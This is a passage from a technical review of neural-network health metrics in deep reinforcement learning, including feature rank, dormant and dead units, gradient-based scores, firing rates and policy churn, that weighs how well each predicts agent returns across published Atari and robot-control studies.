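These interventions change the features directly, but the penalty also limits their overall size by holding down the largest singular value. The improvement may come from that limit rather than from the extra directions. Kumar and colleagues concluded that the penalty treats a symptom and leaves the root cause in place.

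### Capacity loss

In *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022) studied plasticity loss, which they call *capacity loss*. They trained saved copies of an agent's network for a fixed number of steps to imitate a randomly initialised network, then measured the remaining error. If the network is losing capacity, this error is larger for copies saved later in the agent's training.

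In an experiment without reinforcement learning, networks learned 30 random target functions in a row on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, with the same training budget for each. Small networks fitted the later targets worse, while networks with around a million parameters fitted them better. In most Atari games, copies of DQN, Rainbow and QR-DQN (a variant that predicts the whole distribution of returns) saved later in training were also modestly worse at fitting random targets than earlier copies.

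Lyle and colleagues proposed the *feature rank* as a substitute for this test that needs less computation. They divide the feature matrix by the square root of the number of states, then count the singular values above a fixed cut-off. If the singular values after that division are 80, 15, 4.5 and 0.5, and the cut-off is 0.1, the feature rank is 4. If every feature shrank to a thousandth of its size, the feature rank would fall to 0, but the effective rank would stay at 3 because it depends only on the proportions between singular values. The feature rank therefore detects when a network's features shrink towards zero, which the effective rank does not.

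Even so, feature rank did not always agree with the direct test of capacity. Networks also lost capacity in games with frequent rewards, but their feature rank fell consistently only in games with rare rewards, such as Montezuma's Revenge.

Among the games where Rainbow plays worse than humans, it mostly scored below half the human average when its feature rank was low, and tended to score better when the rank was high. However, this comparison is between different games, and rare rewards both lower the rank and make a game hard, so the pattern could arise without rank affecting the score. A single unlucky run on a version of Pong with rarer rewards is more suggestive, because its features collapsed and the agent began to learn only after they had recovered. Lyle and colleagues concluded that a sufficient feature rank seems necessary for learning but does not guarantee it. For example, adding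 a task of predicting random signals raised the rank and helped on Montezuma's Revenge, but it can slow learning in complex games with frequent rewards.

Lyle and colleagues' remedy, InFeR, adds ten extra outputs to the network and trains them to stay near scaled-up copies of their initial values. It tended to raise the feature rank and improved Rainbow overall on 57 Atari games, mostly where Rainbow had been weak, but it slowed learning on some others, including Asteroids. They then tested whether the benefit came simply from giving the final layer more directions to use. They attached the features of an untrained random network to the learned ones, but performance did not improve. The benefit came from the extra training signal's effect on the earlier layers, so the rise in rank may be a by-product.

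### A wider sweep

Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL*, gave the link between rank and return its largest test. They gave the name "rank collapse hypothesis" to the idea that low rank causes poor performance, noting that Kumar and colleagues had not firmly claimed as much. They trained agents offline in three settings and measured their online return:

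- On Atari, they trained mainly DQN agents on recorded play, for between 2 million and 100 million updates.
- On bsuite, a collection of small diagnostic tasks such as balancing a pole, they could afford calculations that are too expensive for larger networks.
- On DeepMind Lab, a 3D world that the agent sees only in part, they used networks with a memory.

In a narrow sweep on Atari, with one algorithm, a batch size of 32 and a few learning rates, Gulcehre and colleagues found that agents with a higher effective rank earned more reward. When they added other models and a wider range of settings, the relationship disappeared and almost reversed. Some agents with collapsed rank played as well as the best agents in the narrow sweep, and some with high rank played poorly. On DeepMind Lab, they found no strong correlation within each type of agent or across all of them.

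In a typical DQN run, the rank first fell within a handful of updates, sometimes below 10, while the agent learned simple behaviour. This early collapse did no visible harm. The rank then rose and levelled off as the agent learned to earn high returns. In some runs it later collapsed again, often to 1, and the return usually collapsed too. By then many units had died, which limits the rank directly. A layer of 512 units with 400 dead ones cannot have a rank above 112.

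The agent went through all three phases on Ms. Pac-Man but never left the first on Ice Hockey, where the recorded player was poor and most of the data amounted to random exploration. Among 12 learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.01, the lowest left the agent stuck in the first phase and the highest pushed it quickly into the last, so the rank was low at both ends of the range and highest in between. A low rank alone therefore doesn't show whether the learning rate is too low or too high.

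Rank and return were also only loosely related when the amount of data varied. Agents trained on 5% of the Atari data had very low rank and return, and more data generally raised both. But agents trained on all the data sometimes got higher returns than those trained on half of it, despite having a lower rank. In Zaxxon, the agent trained on all the data did worse at the end of training, although its rank was the same or higher.

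### ReLU, tanh and the treatment effects

The activation function, the rule that turns a unit's input into its output, explains much of the disagreement between the sweeps. A ReLU unit outputs zero for any negative input and can get stuck at zero, while a tanh unit maps its input smoothly to a value between −1 and 1. Gulcehre and colleagues trained offline DQN with 256 combinations of settings on the Atari games Asterix, where rewards are frequent, and Gravitar, where they are rare. Rank and return correlated strongly for ReLU networks but not for tanh networks.

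They also estimated what they call the average treatment effect of a high rank. They split the runs at a chosen quantile of effective rank, for example into the lowest quarter and the rest, and subtracted the low-rank group's average score from the high-rank group's. Scores are normalised, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Game | Activation | Split at 25% | Split at 50% | Split at 75% | Split at 95% |
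|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | ReLU | 0.079 ± 0.018 | 0.089 ± 0.025 | 0.112 ± 0.040 | 0.110 ± 0.085 |
| Asterix | tanh | −0.014 ± 0.004 | 0.009 ± 0.005 (sign doubtful) | −0.005 ± 0.006 | 0.020 ± 0.017 |
| Asterix | both | 0.019 ± 0.010 | 0.007 ± 0.013 | 0.005 ± 0.019 | −0.031 ± 0.011 |
| Gravitar | ReLU | 1.654 ± 0.150 | 1.146 ± 0.163 | 1.105 ± 0.256 | 1.688 ± 0.564 |
| Gravitar | tanh | 0.028 ± 0.090 | 0.185 ± 0.118 | 0.242 ± 0.167 | 0.054 ± 0.265 |
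| Gravitar | both | 0.954 ± 0.077 | 0.569 ± 0.098 | 0.496 ± 0.141 | 0.412 ± 0.206 |

For ReLU networks the high-rank group did better at every split, and by far more on Gravitar than on Asterix. For tanh networks the differences were small and inconsistent. (The published p-value for the doubtful entry is 0.996, which fits a negative effect, so the table has probably lost a minus sign.)

Gulcehre and colleagues sorted runs by rank after training rather than applying a treatment, so the low-rank group may contain more runs with a harmful learning rate. They acknowledge that other factors, such as dead units, may affect both rank and return, in which case the "treatment effect" they report is not causal.

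Switching from ReLU to tanh raised the final rank of the learned features by about 67, and cutting the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.00003 lowered it by about 54. The other changes tested, such as using 5% of the data, shifted it by 15 or less. Because tanh raised the rank so much without reliably improving the agents, mixing the two activation functions in one sweep weakens any correlation between rank and return.

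The same pattern appeared on other benchmarks. On DeepMind Lab, the rank did not collapse in memory networks with tanh, but it did when the researchers replaced tanh with ReLU or used a plain ReLU network instead. On the bsuite tasks, ReLU networks also lost rank faster than tanh networks.

### High rank with low return

In several other experiments by Gulcehre and colleagues, rank and return did not move together. One added CURL, an auxiliary loss that trains the network to recognise when two randomly altered images come from the same screen. With a weight close to 1, CURL prevented the collapse of rank on Atari, but the agents' returns were lower. Moderate weights changed neither rank nor return much. The researchers speculate that returns fell with the high weight because a network forced to keep many directions cannot learn to ignore irrelevant parts of the screen.

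Rank and reward were also mismatched in behaviour cloning, where the network learns to copy the recorded player's actions. With the standard settings, its rank stayed much higher than DQN's, but it earned less reward. Cloning also lost rank at high learning rates. It involves no bootstrapping, so bootstrapping cannot be the only cause of rank collapse.

Gulcehre and colleagues also compared these two types of agent in the one experiment that altered the game after training. They shifted or rescaled the screen images in six Atari games while the agents played, and measured the fraction of its normal score that each agent kept. They summarised the results as the area under the curve of this fraction against the strength of the alteration. DQN, which had the lower rank, coped better with the unfamiliar images, scoring 2.04 against 1.26 for cloning when the images shifted and 1.60 against 0.87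 when they changed scale. The two algorithms differ in too many other ways for this to show that low rank helps, but the result is evidence against reading high rank as a sign of good generalisation.

Further experiments paired an active agent, which plays and learns, with a passive one, which learns from exactly the same batches but never chooses an action. The passive agent ended with a lower rank and usually a far lower return, but the difference in rank seemed too small to explain the difference in return. Agents performed better with the Adam optimiser than with the older RMSProp, even though their rank tended to be lower with Adam.

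In a variation, the researchers copied an agent after 50 million frames, stopped the original from learning, and kept training the copy on the original's gameplay. With Q-learning, the copy's rank stayed flat while its return collapsed. With Monte Carlo targets, its rank rose, consistent with the collapse hypothesis, but its return still fell, though less steeply in most games.

### Choosing a learning rate by rank

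A metric could help researchers choose among agents trained offline even if it has no causal role. Gulcehre and colleagues tested this with ReLU networks and 12 learning rates, where they had already seen a strong correlation. For each Atari game, they picked the learning rate that gave either the highest effective rank or the fewest dead units, and compared the resulting agent with the best one available.

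They report the shortfall as *simple regret*, where lower is better. In one sentence they describe 1 as the best choice, but they call a regret of 0.24 good and one of 0.45 poor.

| Rule for choosing | Regret after 2 million updates | Regret after 20 million updates |
|---|---|---|
| Highest effective rank | 0.24 ± 0.12 | 0.40 ± 0.07 |
| Fewest dead units | 0.45 ± 0.11 | 0.25 ± 0.12 |

Selecting by rank did better after 2 million updates, the more usual length of training on this dataset, and selecting by the number of dead units did better after 20 million, when the rank had collapsed for most learning rates. The uncertainties are standard errors over five runs. If we treat the errors as independent, the two rules differ by only slightly more than one standard error at either point, so the reversal may be partly noise. Even if it is real, a researcher would have to know how far training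 had progressed before choosing a rule. Gulcehre and colleagues judged both metrics unreliable for selection in general, but still consider them useful to monitor in ReLU networks.

### Lower effective dimension, higher scores

Le Lan and colleagues found what seems to be the opposite relationship when they measured the effective dimension of five well-known value-based agents, including DQN and Rainbow, on 60 Atari games over 200 million frames. Agents with higher scores typically had a lower effective dimension, and the order of the five from lowest to highest effective dimension matched their order from best to worst performance.

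Ranking five agents by highest score and by lowest effective dimension would give the same order by chance only once in 120 tries, so the match is probably not luck. But the agents use different learning algorithms, and any part of an algorithm might raise the score and lower the effective dimension without one causing the other. The effective dimensions are also only estimates, which Le Lan and colleagues made from 32,768 recorded states because nobody can list every state of an Atari game.

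They also added an auxiliary loss that keeps the features of each state small. In offline training with 5% of the recorded data from 17 games, an agent with this loss scored higher on every game than the same agent without it. Its effective dimension was lower during the first 80 stages of training, as intended. But the loss also prevented the drop in rank that Kumar and colleagues had described, so the experiment cannot show which change produced the gain.

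The result is compatible with a benefit from high rank. Effective dimension is at least as large as rank, but with thousands of states it can be much larger, and features can cover many directions without singling out individual states.

### When lost rank comes back

A collapse of rank can be temporary. *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on a simulated task in which a robot finger spins an object. The researchers collected 1,000 random steps, then made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates without any new data before continuing training normally. The network's value estimates grew far too large, and the more of these updates the network received, the later the agents started learning.

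After the extra updates, some agents slowly unlearned their inflated values. In others, the values dropped suddenly from very high to very low, and the rank of the features dropped too. (Hussing and colleagues call their measure of rank "effective dimension", but it is not the quantity Le Lan and colleagues defined.) When new data arrived, some of these networks regained their rank and went on learning, while others remained stuck, so a low rank at one moment is not a good reason to abandon a run. Hussing and colleagues attribute these problems to the exploding values. Rescaling every feature vector to length 1 stopped the explosion and let the agent learn straight away.

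### Rank in PPO agents

The research so far mostly concerned value networks. *No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2024) examined the policy networks of PPO agents on six Atari games and four simulated robot tasks. Its measure of rank adds up squared singular values, whereas effective rank adds up the values themselves. For the singular values 80, 15, 4.5 and 0.5 and a threshold of 0.01, its measure gives 2 and effective rank gives 3.

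The rank of the policy network declined in five of the six Atari games and in seven of the eight robot experiments, which tested each task with both ReLU and tanh. More passes over each round of data made it decline sooner. The return also eventually collapsed in three Atari games and three robot tasks. This broadens the earlier findings, because the compounding mechanism of Kumar and colleagues does not directly apply to a policy network, which is not trained towards its own value estimates.

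The collapsed policies had high entropy because all the units in the last hidden layer had died, so the network output the same nearly uniform distribution over actions in every state. Someone who tracked only entropy might conclude that such an agent was still exploring.

Moalla and colleagues explained why PPO's clipping fails to prevent such rapid damage. Clipping uses each state's own data and does not control how updates for other states affect an action's probability there. Suppose a collapsed network has a single working feature, and its value in state y is a positive multiple of its value in state x. An update that raises the probability of an action in y also raises it in x, even if the probability in x has already passed its clipping limit. If the multiple is negative, raising the probability in one state lowers it in the other. With many independent features, such side effects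 tend to be small.

Measurements on the Atari game Phoenix fit this account. Probabilities moved far beyond the limit when the rank was very low, but at high ranks there was no significant correlation between the rank and how far they moved. Moalla and colleagues say their causal account holds mainly close to collapse, which on Atari seems to begin at single-digit ranks. Gulcehre and colleagues had also found poor returns only where the rank was extremely low. On this evidence, rank is more useful for warning of collapse than for comparing healthy agents.

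In most of these environments, the rank of the value network fell only after the policy had started to fail and rewards had become rarer, so low rank was at least partly a consequence of poor play.

Their remedy, PFO, penalises changes in the inputs to the hidden units from one policy to the next. It raised the rank, and it eliminated the collapses in return on the games Phoenix and NameThisGame. It also reduced the number of dead units and kept the network's internal signals smaller, so the higher rank may not be what prevented the collapses.

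Another intervention lowered the rank, but whether play improved or worsened depended on the rewards. Moalla and colleagues let the policy and the value function share all their layers except the last. On Phoenix and NameThisGame, the highest ranks became much lower, but the worst returns improved. On Gravitar, where rewards are rare, both the rank and the return collapsed completely. To test whether rare rewards were responsible, they hid 90% of the rewards in Phoenix at random, and sharing layers became harmful there too.

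Researchers still log rank, but it remains hard to interpret. *PRIME* (2026) reports it for teams of drones trained with a multi-agent version of PPO, in networks with 32 units per hidden layer. Plain training gave the highest rank, about 8 to 10, and an average return of 58.1. The proposed reset method had a rank of 7 to 8 and a return of 72.6, and a cruder reset method had a rank of 5 to 6 and a return of 39.4. Kendall's τ between rank and return is 0.33 across the three methods, but three points are too few to establish a correlation, and each return comes from only two runs. *PRIME* attributes the high rank under plain training to noise from the many dormant units, but the published comparison does not test that explanation.

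## Dormant and dead units

A layer's rank cannot exceed its number of working units, so counting idle units is a simpler check on a network than measuring rank. But researchers use different thresholds for calling a unit idle, and nearly all their experiments with agents measured return on the agents' training tasks rather than on new ones.

### The dormancy score

Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the usual definition. They run a batch of states through the network, average the absolute value of each unit's output over the batch, and compare the units within a layer:

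score of a unit = its mean activation / average of the mean activations in its layer

A unit is dormant at threshold τ if its score is τ or less. Suppose a layer has four units with mean activations of 0.01, 1, 1 and 1.99. Their average is 1, so the scores are the same four numbers. At a threshold of 0.025, the first unit is dormant, so 25% of the layer's units are dormant. At a threshold of 0, no unit is dormant.

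Under Sokar and colleagues' formula, the scores in a layer always average 1, but they also write that the scores sum to 1. In a layer of 512 units, scores that summed to 1 would average about 0.002, so nearly every unit would be dormant at a threshold of 0.025.

Because the score is relative, it cannot detect when all of a layer's activations shrink by the same factor. A layer of four equally active units has no dormant units at any of the usual thresholds, however small its output becomes. Units can also be classed as dormant when their own activity has not changed. If three units have a mean activation of 1 and the fourth grows to 397, the average rises to 100 and the other three become dormant at a threshold of 0.025. If every unit outputs exactly zero, as in the collapsed PPO policies that Moalla and colleagues studied, the score is 0 divided by 0, and the result depends on how the software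 handles that case.

Dormant units differ from dead and saturated ones:

| Type of unit | Output across the batch | Gradient reaching its weights | Dormancy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead ReLU | zero on every state | none | 0 |
| Weakly active ReLU | small, or large on only a few states | some | low |
| Always-on ReLU | positive on every state | normal | usually ordinary or high |
| Saturated tanh | close to 1 or −1 on every state | almost none | about 1 or higher |

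For ReLU networks, "dormant at threshold 0" and "dead" mean the same thing. At higher thresholds, the dormant count also includes units that still work. A unit that outputs 1 on one state in a hundred, in a layer with an average activation of 1, has a score of 0.01, but it might be the unit that responds when a key appears on the screen. A saturated tanh unit has nearly stopped learning but isn't counted as dormant.

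### Resetting dormant units

Sokar and colleagues found that the share of units dormant at threshold 0 rose steadily as DQN agents trained on Atari games. The same happened in a more data-efficient variant of DQN and in SAC, a method for controlling simulated robots that trains a policy network (the actor) alongside a value network (the critic).

Sokar and colleagues traced the rise in dormant units mainly to moving targets. When they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with fixed labels, the number of dormant units fell. When they shuffled the labels every 20 passes through the data, the number rose, with a jump at each shuffle. Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2025), in *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents*, saw the same rise in a similar experiment, along with a fall in effective rank. Offline DQN agents, whose data never change, also accumulated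 dormant units, but the number fell when Sokar and colleagues gave them fixed random targets. Switching from ReLU to leaky ReLU, which passes on a weak signal for negative inputs, reduced the number only slightly, so ReLU's flat region was only a small part of the problem.

The evidence that dormant units harm performance is less direct. Agents with a higher replay ratio had more dormant units and lower scores, but the extra updates could have caused both. Cutting the learning rate to a quarter reduced dormant units and raised scores, but the lower learning rate could also have caused both. Doubling or quadrupling the network's width improved scores slightly while the share of dormant units stayed about the same, so the metric did not reflect whatever made the wider networks better.

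Dormant units also seem to do little harm by their presence alone. When Sokar and colleagues deleted units as they went dormant, the agents played as well as before. Any harm probably comes from leaving the network with fewer units to learn with. To test this, the researchers trained a network with many dormant units to imitate a strong agent. It got worse during training, while a freshly initialised network kept improving. But a heavily trained network differs from a fresh one in many ways, including the size of its weights, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the dormant units.

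Sokar and colleagues' remedy, ReDo, finds the dormant units every 1,000 steps, gives them new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so the network's output barely changes at the reset. On 17 Atari games, ordinary DQN's scores collapsed as the replay ratio rose from 0.25 to 2, while DQN with ReDo benefited from the extra updates. At a replay ratio of 1, ReDo also beat two simpler remedies, periodically resetting a whole layer and penalising large weights. Sokar and colleagues tuned ReDo's settings on five of the same 17 games, which may bias the comparison slightly in ReDo's favour.

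They then tested whether it matters which units get reset. Three versions of the method reset the same share of units on the same schedule, starting at 10% and falling to zero, but chose either the lowest-scoring, random or highest-scoring units. Performance collapsed when the reset units were random or highest-scoring. So the score does identify units that the agent can spare. But this doesn't show that the number of such units predicts return, because resetting useful units would hurt any agent, however many dormant units it had.

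In robot control tasks, SAC agents accumulated dormant units too, but ReDo did not raise their returns. Sokar and colleagues suggest that the networks were larger than these tasks required. When they halved the width of the networks on Ant, a four-legged robot, the average return was 4,472 with ReDo and 3,964 without, but the uncertainties (648 and 953) were larger than the difference.

All of these scores come from the games and robot tasks that the agents trained on. Sokar and colleagues did not test any agent on unseen levels.

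### Gradients instead of activations

Low activation is a reasonable sign of trouble in a plain stack of ReLU layers, but many newer agents use other designs. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, give three reasons why activation misleads in these networks:

- **Residual paths.** These add a block's input to its output. The sum can be large even if a unit inside the block contributes nothing, so activations measured after the sum do not reveal what each unit does.
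- **Layer normalisation.** This rescales all the activations in a layer to a standard average and spread, so a unit's value afterwards depends on the other units as well as on its own behaviour.
- **Other activation functions.** An output near zero means that a ReLU unit is nearly silent, but a tanh unit is at its most responsive there.

They propose GraMa, which keeps the form of the dormancy score but replaces activations with gradients:

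gradient score of a unit = its mean gradient size / average of the mean gradient sizes in its layer

Suppose the four units from before, with activations of 0.01, 1, 1 and 1.99, have mean gradient sizes of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0. The average is 0.2, so the gradient scores are 1.5, 1.5, 1 and 0. The dormancy score would flag the first unit, which is barely active but still learning, while the gradient score flags the fourth, which is the most active but has stopped learning.

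For ReLU networks without these extra features, Liu and colleagues prove that every dead unit also has a gradient score of 0. Their formula is ambiguous about which gradient it uses, but the proof uses the gradient that reaches the unit's incoming weights. Implementations should use this gradient too, because the gradient with respect to a dead unit's output can be nonzero. The gradient score also has a similar limitation to the dormancy score, since it cannot detect a layer in which all the gradients shrink together.

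Liu and colleagues compared ReDo's score with the gradient score in BRO-net, a network with residual paths and layer normalisation, which they trained to make a simulated dog walk. ReDo reset many units that had large gradients and missed many that had small ones. This comparison is partly circular, because the researchers used gradient size to define which units could still learn. Their pruning test is more convincing. The agent's return fell less when they removed the units classified as inactive by the gradient score than when they removed those classified as inactive by ReDo's score.

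ReGraMa is a reset method that works like ReDo but uses the gradient score. The table shows returns relative to plain BRO-net, with standard deviations over three runs. Continual backpropagation (CBP), another reset method, judges a unit by its activation and outgoing weights together.

| Method | Humanoid Stand | Humanoid Run | Dog Stand | Dog Walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReGraMa | 1.21 ± 0.03 | 1.16 ± 0.08 | 1.12 ± 0.08 | 1.08 ± 0.04 |
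| ReDo | 1.17 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.03 | 0.92 ± 0.12 | 0.94 ± 0.06 |
| CBP | 1.18 ± 0.02 | 0.99 ± 0.12 | 1.06 ± 0.04 | 1.09 ± 0.07 |

ReGraMa had a higher average than ReDo on all four tasks, and ReDo did worse than using no resets on three of them. CBP did marginally better than ReGraMa on Dog Walk, although Liu and colleagues write that ReGraMa consistently outperformed every competitor. Each method had three runs, so the smaller differences are not reliable.

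These results show that the gradient score is a better guide to which units to reset, but there is less evidence that it predicts return. Liu and colleagues produced four agents with different shares of low-gradient units on Dog Walk by varying how many units ReGraMa reset, and return fell as the share rose. This is a suitable way to test the link, but it covers only four agents on one task, and resetting more units changes other things as well. In another test, using SAC with tanh units on Ant, ReGraMa achieved a higher return than ReDo even though the share of inactive units in its network kept growing.

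Liu and colleagues suggest that underused units may hinder generalisation, which is plausible, but they measured return only on the training tasks. A change to training can even make a network worse at learning new things while improving its generalisation. *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) studied dropout, which switches off random units during training. Networks with more dropout got worse at fitting a series of randomly labelled datasets, but in a different experiment, dropout raised an image classifier's test accuracy by about ten percentage points. A metric that tracked only the ability to fit new data would have been misleading about dropout's effect on unseen images.

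### One name, several thresholds

Even researchers who use the same score choose different thresholds. Sokar and colleagues used a threshold of 0 to show that dormant units accumulate. For ReDo, they used 0.025 at DQN's default replay ratio and 0.1 in most other experiments, because 0.1 gave better performance. Liu and colleagues used 0.02 for ReDo and, in most experiments, 0.01 for their own gradient score. *Load Balancing Neurons* counts a unit as dormant below 0.01.

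These choices can change the count a great deal. Take an invented layer of eight units with scores of 0, 0.005, 0.015, 0.04, 0.08, 2.62, 2.62 and 2.62:

| Threshold | Dormant units | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12.5% |
| 0.01 | 2 | 25% |
| 0.025 | 3 | 37.5% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 62.5% |

An absolute cut-off counts units whose mean activation is below a fixed value, such as 0.00001, without dividing by the layer's average. With this cut-off, only the dead unit counts if this layer's average activation is 1, but all eight units count if the average is 0.000001. The absolute cut-off therefore detects the fading layer that the relative score misses, but it depends on the scale of the network's activations, which can differ between designs for harmless reasons.

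The choice of threshold can change how runs rank by dormant units, and with it any rank correlation with return. Suppose 40% of the units in run A have scores around 0.05 and none are dead, while 10% of the units in run B are dead and the rest are healthy. At a threshold of 0, run B has the larger dormant share. At 0.1, run A's share is four times run B's. A correlation between dormant units and return may therefore hold at one threshold and fail at another, and papers that report a single threshold don't show whether it does. The size of the batch matters much less. Sokar and colleagues found about the same dormant share with 32 states as with 1,024.

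### Firing rates

Counting dormant units misses units that are always on. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) measures each ReLU unit's *firing rate*, the share of inputs on which the signal entering the unit is positive. A unit that fires on 0% of inputs is dead, while one that fires on 100% still learns but passes its input through unchanged, so it does nothing that a linear layer could not do. A unit's on/off state carries the most information when the unit fires on half of the inputs.

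The main experiments train image classifiers on a long series of tasks and measure accuracy on images held out from training. In the first benchmark, a network learns 2,000 tasks in a row, each to tell two kinds of picture apart. With ordinary training, most firing rates fell towards zero, and accuracy on the last hundred tasks averaged 79.0%. ReDo removed nearly all the silent units, but many of the remaining units then fired on 75–95% of inputs, and accuracy reached only 81.7%. A network with batch normalisation and a penalty on large weights, whose firing rates stayed away from both extremes, reached 88.8%.

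ReDo, which is designed to remove dormant units, did worse in the second benchmark, where a network has to recognise a growing number of classes from CIFAR-100. The network ended with 62.3% of its units dormant, compared with 50.0% under ordinary training, and its accuracy was 72.7%, compared with 74.4%.

*Load Balancing Neurons* also tests the effect of controlling the firing rate directly. Without resetting any weights, a small controller adds an offset to each unit's input, raising it slightly when the unit fires too rarely and lowering it when the unit fires too often. With a target firing rate of 50%, accuracy rose from 88.8% to 89.8% on the first benchmark and from 74.4% to 78.0% on the second. This is better causal evidence than a reset can provide, because the controller changes little besides the units' activity.

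Even so, a firing rate closer to 50% is not always better. The most accurate network on the first benchmark, at 91.2%, used layer normalisation without the usual learned scale and shift, and its firing rates were spread from 0% to 100%. Forcing them to 50% lowered its accuracy to 90.7%. Ranking networks by their distance from 50% would have placed the best one too low.

The paper's only test with game-playing agents used Rainbow on six Atari games, with five runs each. Of the four agents tested, the one with the controller had the highest average score in four games and tied for the highest in the other two. The largest proportional improvement over plain Rainbow was in Phoenix, but most of it came from layer normalisation. In that game, plain Rainbow scored 2.5 times the human level, Rainbow with layer normalisation scored 6.3 times, and Rainbow with both layer normalisation and the controller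 scored 7.4 times, with a standard error of more than 1 on each of the last two. These agents played the games they had trained on, so the paper's only evidence about unseen data comes from image classification.

### Screening runs early

Gulcehre and colleagues had tried using dead units to choose a learning rate at the end of training. A metric would save more computation if it could identify bad runs near the start. Fernández-Hernández, Dolz and colleagues (2026), in *When Learning Rates Go Wrong*, tested this with PPO and a metric called the Overfitting-Underfitting Indicator, or OUI. For each unit, they find the share p of a fixed set of states on which the unit is active, then compute

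OUI of a unit = 1 − 2 × |p − ½|

and average over the units. A unit that is active on half of the states scores 1, one that is active on an eighth of them scores 0.25, and a unit that is always off or always on scores 0. OUI therefore treats dead and always-on units alike. Despite its name, it did not measure overfitting in these experiments, which included no unseen levels.

The study trained agents on three simple tasks: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and crossing an empty room. Each task had 10 runs at each of 13 learning rates, for 390 runs in total. The study measured OUI after 10% of training and counted a run as successful if its final return was in the top 20% for its task. In the successful runs, the policy network usually had a high OUI and the value network an intermediate one. At very high learning rates, many of the value network's units became stuck on or off, typically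 before the return had fully collapsed.

They then compared rules for deciding which runs to continue. The strictest useful rule combined a high early return with a good OUI. It kept 11 runs, of which 9 were successful, while a rule using early return alone kept 26 runs, of which 11 were successful. Both rules missed most of the roughly 80 successful runs. When the rules were loose enough to find about 28% of the successful runs, half of the runs selected by OUI were successful, compared with 38% for early return. At that level, combining OUI with early return did no better than early return alone.

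These results are promising, but the runs for each task differed only in their learning rate and random seed. Much of OUI's success may come from its link to the learning rate, which a researcher already knows. Harder tests would be to use OUI to pick the better runs among those with the same learning rate, or to choose the OUI ranges on two tasks and apply them to the third. Fernández-Hernández and colleagues report neither test, and they note that their networks were small.

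They also tested a simpler signal, the share of units that had switched on or off since the previous check. Only 27% of the runs it selected at a similar level were successful, not much better than the 20% or so expected from picking at random. Their mathematical analysis suggests why. For small updates, the chance that a unit switches on or off for a given state grows in proportion to the learning rate. But a unit's OUI changes only if the number of states on which it switches on differs from the number on which it switches off, so units can switch often while their OUI stays the same.

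## Churn: how often an update changes the chosen action

Units that switch on and off affect an agent's play only if the network's outputs change. *Churn* measures that change. Each update trains the network on one small batch, but all states share the same weights, so the update also changes the outputs for states outside the batch. An agent with a table of values, like the one in the corridor, has no churn of this kind, because correcting the entry for B doesn't change the entry for C.

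Researchers compute two versions, usually on states outside the update's batch:

policy churn = share of states whose highest-valued action differs before and after the update

value churn = average size of the change in the estimated action values

Neither version measures what a change costs the agent. Here are three states with invented values for moving left and right:

| State | Before (left, right) | After (left, right) | Preferred action flips? | Value churn | Cost of the new choice |
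|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.001, 1.000 | 1.001, 1.002 | yes | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Y | 1.0, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.9 | yes | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Z | 1.0, 0.2 | 2.0, 1.2 | no | 1.0 | 0 |

The last column assumes that the old values were correct. Policy churn counts the flips in X and Y equally, although the flip in Y loses 800 times as much return. In Z the estimates are far off, but the agent chooses the same action as before. Even if an agent made a flip like the one in X in every state, it would lose at most 0.001/(1 − γ) in discounted return, or 0.1 when γ = 0.99.

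The problem is smaller for policies that assign probabilities to actions, where churn is half the sum of the absolute changes in those probabilities. If an agent picks actions with probability proportional to exp(value/0.01), the update lowers its probability of going left in X from about 52.5% to 47.5%, so the churn is 0.05 instead of 1.

### Churn in Atari agents

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues measured how fast the preferred action changes in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022). They tested two agents on 15 Atari games. Double DQN is a version of DQN that reduces overestimates of action values, while R2D2 has a memory and trains on much larger batches. A single update changed the preferred action in about 9% of states for Double DQN and 6% for R2D2. A DQN agent makes about ten million updates, so at that rate its preferred action in an average state changes around a million times.

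This much churn surprised people in the field. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it takes to change the preferred action in 10% of states. The median answer was 1,000. A network learning to classify handwritten digits changed its label for the average image only about ten times over all of training.

Most of this churn probably does not improve the policy. In Pong, the agent's preferred action still changed in about 5% of states per update after it was playing roughly optimally. This can happen because many policies can earn the same return. For example, while a character is falling, it may not matter which direction the player presses.

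Schaul and colleagues then tested possible causes one at a time:

- **Duplicate actions.** Giving every game the full set of 18 joystick actions, many of them redundant, barely changed the churn, and most flips were not between equivalent actions.
- **Near-ties.** An algorithm that artificially widens the gap between the best action and the rest reduced churn substantially.
- **Shifting data and targets.** They trained agents normally for 50 million frames, then fixed the distribution of the data. Churn stayed at a similar level, even when they also replaced the bootstrapped targets with the returns actually collected.
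- **Depth.** Freezing all layers except the last, which turns the learner into a linear one, made churn drop dramatically.

They concluded that churn needs both a deep network, in which each update can affect every state, and noisy updates. The result for near-ties shows that policy churn partly measures how close the top two actions are in value, which depends on both the game and the agent. The result for duplicate actions may not carry over to ProcGen, where Keshari counted 4 to 11 functionally distinct actions among the 15. A fair count of action changes in ProcGen would treat actions that do the same thing as one.

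### Churn as exploration

Schaul and colleagues argue that high churn helps agents explore. Their Double DQN normally takes a random action 1% of the time. When they removed these random actions after the first 2% of training, the agent still learned well in many games. They then kept the random actions but had the agent choose its other actions with its target network, which changes only once every 120,000 frames. The network being trained still churned, but the policy collecting the data stayed fixed between those changes, and returns fell in some games. When they removed both the random actions and the churn in the agent's behaviour, performance collapsed in most games.

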